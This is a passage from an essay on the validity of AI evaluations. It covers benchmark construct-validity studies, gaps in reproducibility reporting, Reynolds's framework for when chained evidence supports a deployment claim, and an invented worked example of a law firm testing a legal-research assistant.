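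Another risk is that calling an evaluation "valid" would mean little if every evaluator could invent a standard for it. A similar problem can arise with the word "intelligent". *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts realists, who regard intelligence as a single capacity, with pluralists, who see many capacities that have no common measure. Realists can rank systems by combining results from different areas, while strict pluralists reject such rankings. But if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes some successful strategies from others.

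Defenders of claim-based standards can reply that all evaluators would still have to state their target, report their uncertainty, rule out plausible rival explanations and limit their conclusions to what they tested. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) offers a way to record part of this. Evaluators write down which theory they use, which parts of it a task is supposed to test, and why performance counts as evidence for those parts. They don't have to agree on one theory, but readers can see where two evaluations differ.

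These requirements make it harder to get credit for an easy test, because an easy standard supports only a weak claim. They work best if evaluators commit to the claim before seeing the results. Wang gives the example of a rationale that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms. If researchers don't choose a target in advance, they can later take credit for whichever one happens to fit. But even with a card, a company can meet the standard for a weak claim and advertise a stronger one, as developers do when they present a GPQA score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning.

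The reply only partly succeeds on comparability. Evaluators can directly compare two systems tested against the same claim under the same conditions, but not when one has a benchmark score and the other has trial results. A single causal standard wouldn't solve this either. One study might find that AI raises novices' success rate by ten percentage points, and another that altering a model's internal activity lowers its refusal rate by ten points. Both are causal effects in the same unit, but ranking or averaging them would make no sense.

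## What evidence must accompany a score for a given claim?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often the creators of language-model benchmarks back up what they say their benchmarks measure. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 of these and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

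Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measures, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% is a generous count, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The other figures are also approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences.

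Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon, choosing representative items, reporting uncertainty and studying the errors. They use the AIME mathematics competition to show why the choice of items matters. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. They accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

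### What published scores leave out

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, their database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings usually missing were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

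Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Independent checks matter because reports often disagree. Of the 181 groups of results that could be compared across organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the database. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, their program had matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly, so it may sometimes have compared results from different tests. The harness can also cause large differences. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another.

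The coalition also found that the median benchmark had entries for only three of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). This mostly reflects missing documentation cards, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one in the database. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for those without. Some benchmark creators may have published the information elsewhere, so the median may overstate how much is undocumented.

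Reuel and colleagues propose an Evaluation Card that combines details of the benchmark, the test run and the model. It traces each score to its exact origin. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500. The card also shows whether the basic settings are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other reports differ. It doesn't grade the evaluation, but Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation when it only shows that the evaluation is well documented.

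Even with a complete card, readers would still have to work out which claims the score supports. Official guidance doesn't always help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document.

### When two sound results don't add up

People who want to use a system often combine results from several studies. Reynolds warns that good evidence for each step is not automatically good evidence for the whole chain. He writes this as:

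$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

$\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that an inference $C$ has enough support for its intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference consisting of $C_1$ followed by $C_2$.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant text. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will be reliable, because neither study measured how often the application misses a controlling case, a precedent that the court has to follow. If it misses one on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect, even if both studies are correct.

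Something similar happened with the legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucination. Reynolds notes that, besides invented content, Magesh and colleagues found incomplete answers on more than 60% of queries to the Thomson Reuters tool. A promise of real citations doesn't address incomplete answers.

To find such gaps, Reynolds compares five fields at the point where one study ends and the next begins. The table shows these fields for a legal benchmark and a law firm's intended use.

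| Field | Legal benchmark | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a database, prompts and lawyers' review |
| Population | New questions from specified templates | Research requests that meet a written rule |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Right or wrong answers | Serious defects left in final memos |
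| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every field, though people may describe both as "legal tasks". For each difference, the evaluator needs evidence that the result carries over.

A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts. The one with the higher benchmark score produces ten defective drafts, all with missing cases, and the other produces 40, all with invented citations. Reviewers catch every draft with invented citations but only half the drafts with missing cases, so they catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. The five they miss all come from the higher-scoring system.

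| System | Defective drafts | Expected to remain if reviewers catch 90% | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Lower benchmark score | 40 | 4 | 0 |

The benchmark correctly predicted which system would write better drafts, and the 90% is also correct. Together they still give the wrong ranking for the final memos. To see why, let $B$ be the benchmark score, $D$ the state of the draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo:

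$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

The first factor is the chance that a draft of a given kind, from a system with a given score, leads to a given final result. The evaluator has only the average of this chance over both systems. That average would be enough if review worked equally well on defective drafts from either system, but here it works better on those from the lower-scoring system.

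Reynolds agrees that the evaluator should have counted missing cases and invented citations separately, and says the problem would then be a mismatch that anyone could find by comparing fields. But someone must first know enough about legal work to suspect that the type of defect matters.

### Chain, convergence or replacement?

Studies form a chain when the conclusion of one is the starting point of the next. For example, researchers might find in one study that benchmark scores predict defects in drafts across many systems, and in the next that defects in drafts predict defects in reviewed memos.

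Studies converge when they separately support the same claim. For example, a benchmark, an expert's assessment and an experiment on a model's reasoning steps could each provide evidence that the model reasons well. Their agreement strengthens the claim, but less so if all three use the same source material.

A later study replaces an earlier one when it tests the intended use directly and doesn't depend on the earlier result. Reynolds suggests asking whether the final claim would still have support without the earlier study. If it would, the two studies probably don't form a chain.

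This may seem to add little to the argument-based view of validity. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) already asks evaluators to judge whether the whole argument is complete, and a complete argument would include the assumption that one study's result fits the next.

Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has room for such assumptions. But he replies that Kane's principle, "a chain is only as strong as its weakest link", assumes there is a chain. In AI, developers, researchers and customers often produce their results separately, and someone else combines them later. The five fields give that person a routine for checking whether the results connect.

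This is a fair defence of the method as a practical tool, so the method's value depends on whether it helps evaluators catch mistakes. Reynolds has not tested whether it does, but he suggests that researchers compare evaluators' decisions with and without it. He also admits that someone could fill in every field and still have poor evidence.

### A law firm tests an assistant

Reynolds works through an example, with all results invented, in which an employment-law group in Ontario is considering an AI assistant. The assistant uses a model with a high score on legal questions that come with the relevant text. The firm wants it to search a legal database and draft one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee is likely to be owed. Lawyers will check every memo line by line.

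The firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on old files. It then freezes the setup, including the model, the database index, the prompts and the review instructions, and tests the assistant on 200 later requests of each kind, all from different client files. Before the assistant writes anything, two lawyers independently list the legal authorities that each memo must cite. Otherwise the firm might accept whatever the assistant found as the right answer.

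The assistant writes two drafts for each request. For the second, the testers add similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the assistant's search results, which shouldn't change the legal answer. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and blind scorers count defects before and after the review. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, a cited passage doesn't support the point, or a required authority is missing.

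The firm decides in advance that it will tolerate defects in 3% of final memos. It also decides that no final memo may contain a citation that leads nowhere, whatever the other results. The claim that defects stay below 3% is supported if the upper 95% bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no such citation remains. It is refuted if the lower bound is above 3% or if such a citation remains. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

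| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on final defect rate | Dead citations in final memos | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper: 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper: 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower: 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
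| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower: 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The upper bound is the defect rate at which the firm would see so few defects only 5% of the time. For one defect in 200 memos, it is the value of $p$ that solves:

$$(1-p)^{200} + 200p(1-p)^{199} = 0.05$$

The solution is 2.35%, which is below the tolerance. With two defects, the bound rises to 3.11%. If the true rate were exactly 3%, the firm would see two or fewer defects about 5.9% of the time, slightly too often to meet its standard. With 18 defects, even the lower bound of 5.90% is well above the tolerance.

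The result doesn't settle whether irrelevant cases make the memos worse, so the firm needs to test more requests with irrelevant cases added. If another 200 produced two more defects, the upper bound on the defect rate for all 400 would be about 2.3%. But a firm that plans to look at the data twice should set a stricter rule. Including the ordinary requests would also narrow the interval, but they provide no evidence about the defect rate when irrelevant cases are added.

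The two types of request also need separate results. Under ordinary search, the pooled defect rate would be 19 out of 400, or 4.75%, which greatly overstates the rate for termination clauses and greatly understates it for notice periods. The benefit of review also differs between the two types. Review reduced defective termination memos by 97%. If the firm had applied that figure to its 52 defective drafts on notice periods, it would have expected one or two defective final memos, but there were 18.

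Finding no dead citations in 200 memos still leaves open a rate of up to about 1.5%. The bounds also assume that the requests are independent, but the same lawyers review many of them, and a real study would have to allow for that. The firm chose the 3% itself and has to justify it by the harm a defective memo could cause.

### Why the local test replaces the benchmark

The firm now has evidence for using the assistant on termination clauses, with ordinary search and full review. That evidence doesn't confirm that the benchmark score was a good guide, because the firm tested only one system and couldn't see whether higher scores went with fewer defects.

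The firm would have reached the same conclusion without the benchmark. In Reynolds's terms, the local test has replaced the benchmark as evidence for this decision. The score may still help the firm choose which products to test.

The local result doesn't extend to another office, a lighter review or a later version of the model. For notice periods, the firm could limit the assistant to search suggestions if it had planned that option in advance. It shouldn't wait to see which requests went well and then permit only those.

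### Cost, confidentiality and leaked questions

A test like this is expensive because two lawyers have to list authorities for 400 requests, other lawyers review 800 drafts, and scorers read each memo before and after review. A small firm could instead audit some closed cases, run the assistant alongside its ordinary work without using the output, and record any incidents. Reynolds accepts this lighter evidence for a narrower, conditional use, as long as the firm records what remains unknown, such as the rate of rare failures.

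Sharing results can reduce everyone's costs. Batzner and colleagues built a public store of evaluation results in a common format, which can include the answer to every item. They estimate that repeating the runs in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the cost of testing agents. But the store is useful only if companies contribute the details of their tests, which many leave out.

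Confidentiality is harder to handle. A law firm can't publish its clients' files, and a developer may not want to reveal its training data. Reynolds suggests secure access, independent auditors, or derived data detailed enough to check the claim. For instance, the firm could publish the number of missing authorities for each type of request without the memos themselves. An average over all requests would protect clients just as well, but readers couldn't use it to check the claim about termination clauses.

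Published test questions can end up in a model's training data even if its developer acts in good faith. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for leaks when creating a benchmark and keeping some items secret. Benchmark creators can also generate new items automatically, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

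A trusted organisation can also run the test. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in August 2026 to test models on data their developers haven't seen. It starts with image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text.

Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 flawed tasks in the airline benchmark only because they could read the tasks and the agents' logs. If a benchmark has to stay secret, an independent auditor should at least inspect the questions and the scoring.

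### Who can supply the evidence?

Developers know which version of a model they tested and can find out what data it was trained on, but they don't know which requests a law firm receives or whether its lawyers catch the model's errors. The firm knows both but can't see the training data. Independent researchers can test the model and the firm's workflow only if they have access to them.

The table lists the minimum evidence that must accompany a score for each kind of claim. It covers Reynolds's four roles of a score and adds explanation and reasoning.

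| Claim | Minimum added evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Description: "It got 88 of these 100 questions right." | The model version, harness, settings and scoring rule | Whoever ran the test |
| Measurement: "It has strong legal ability." | A definition of the ability, items that cover it, and scores that agree more with other tests of it than with tests of other abilities | Benchmark creators, and researchers with results from many models |
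| Prediction: "It will do well on new cases." | Results on a sample of the new cases, from several systems if the claim is that scores predict success | Developers for new test items, and users for their own work |
| Explanation: "It improved because of its new training data." | A comparison in which only the suspected cause changes | Developers for training, and anyone with sufficient access for prompts and harnesses |
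| Reasoning: "It works the answers out." | Tests that rule out recall and shortcuts, and evidence that the answers depend on the claimed steps | Researchers for altered items, and developers for training data and full reasoning traces |
| Deployment: "Our lawyers should use it." | Results from the complete workflow, including the harm from errors, and a comparison with the alternatives | The organisation that will use it, with technical details from the developer |

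Reynolds regards a claim as unready for testing if nobody can supply the evidence for it. For example, a developer can't promise that a product will protect clients from harm if no one records which defects reach the clients.

The evidence for deployment can also become outdated when a provider updates its model. The firm can then reuse its lists of authorities and its scoring rules, but it needs new drafts. If the provider won't let customers keep a fixed version or tell them what has changed, Reynolds advises authorising a narrower use. Sometimes frequent updates will make the intended use impractical.
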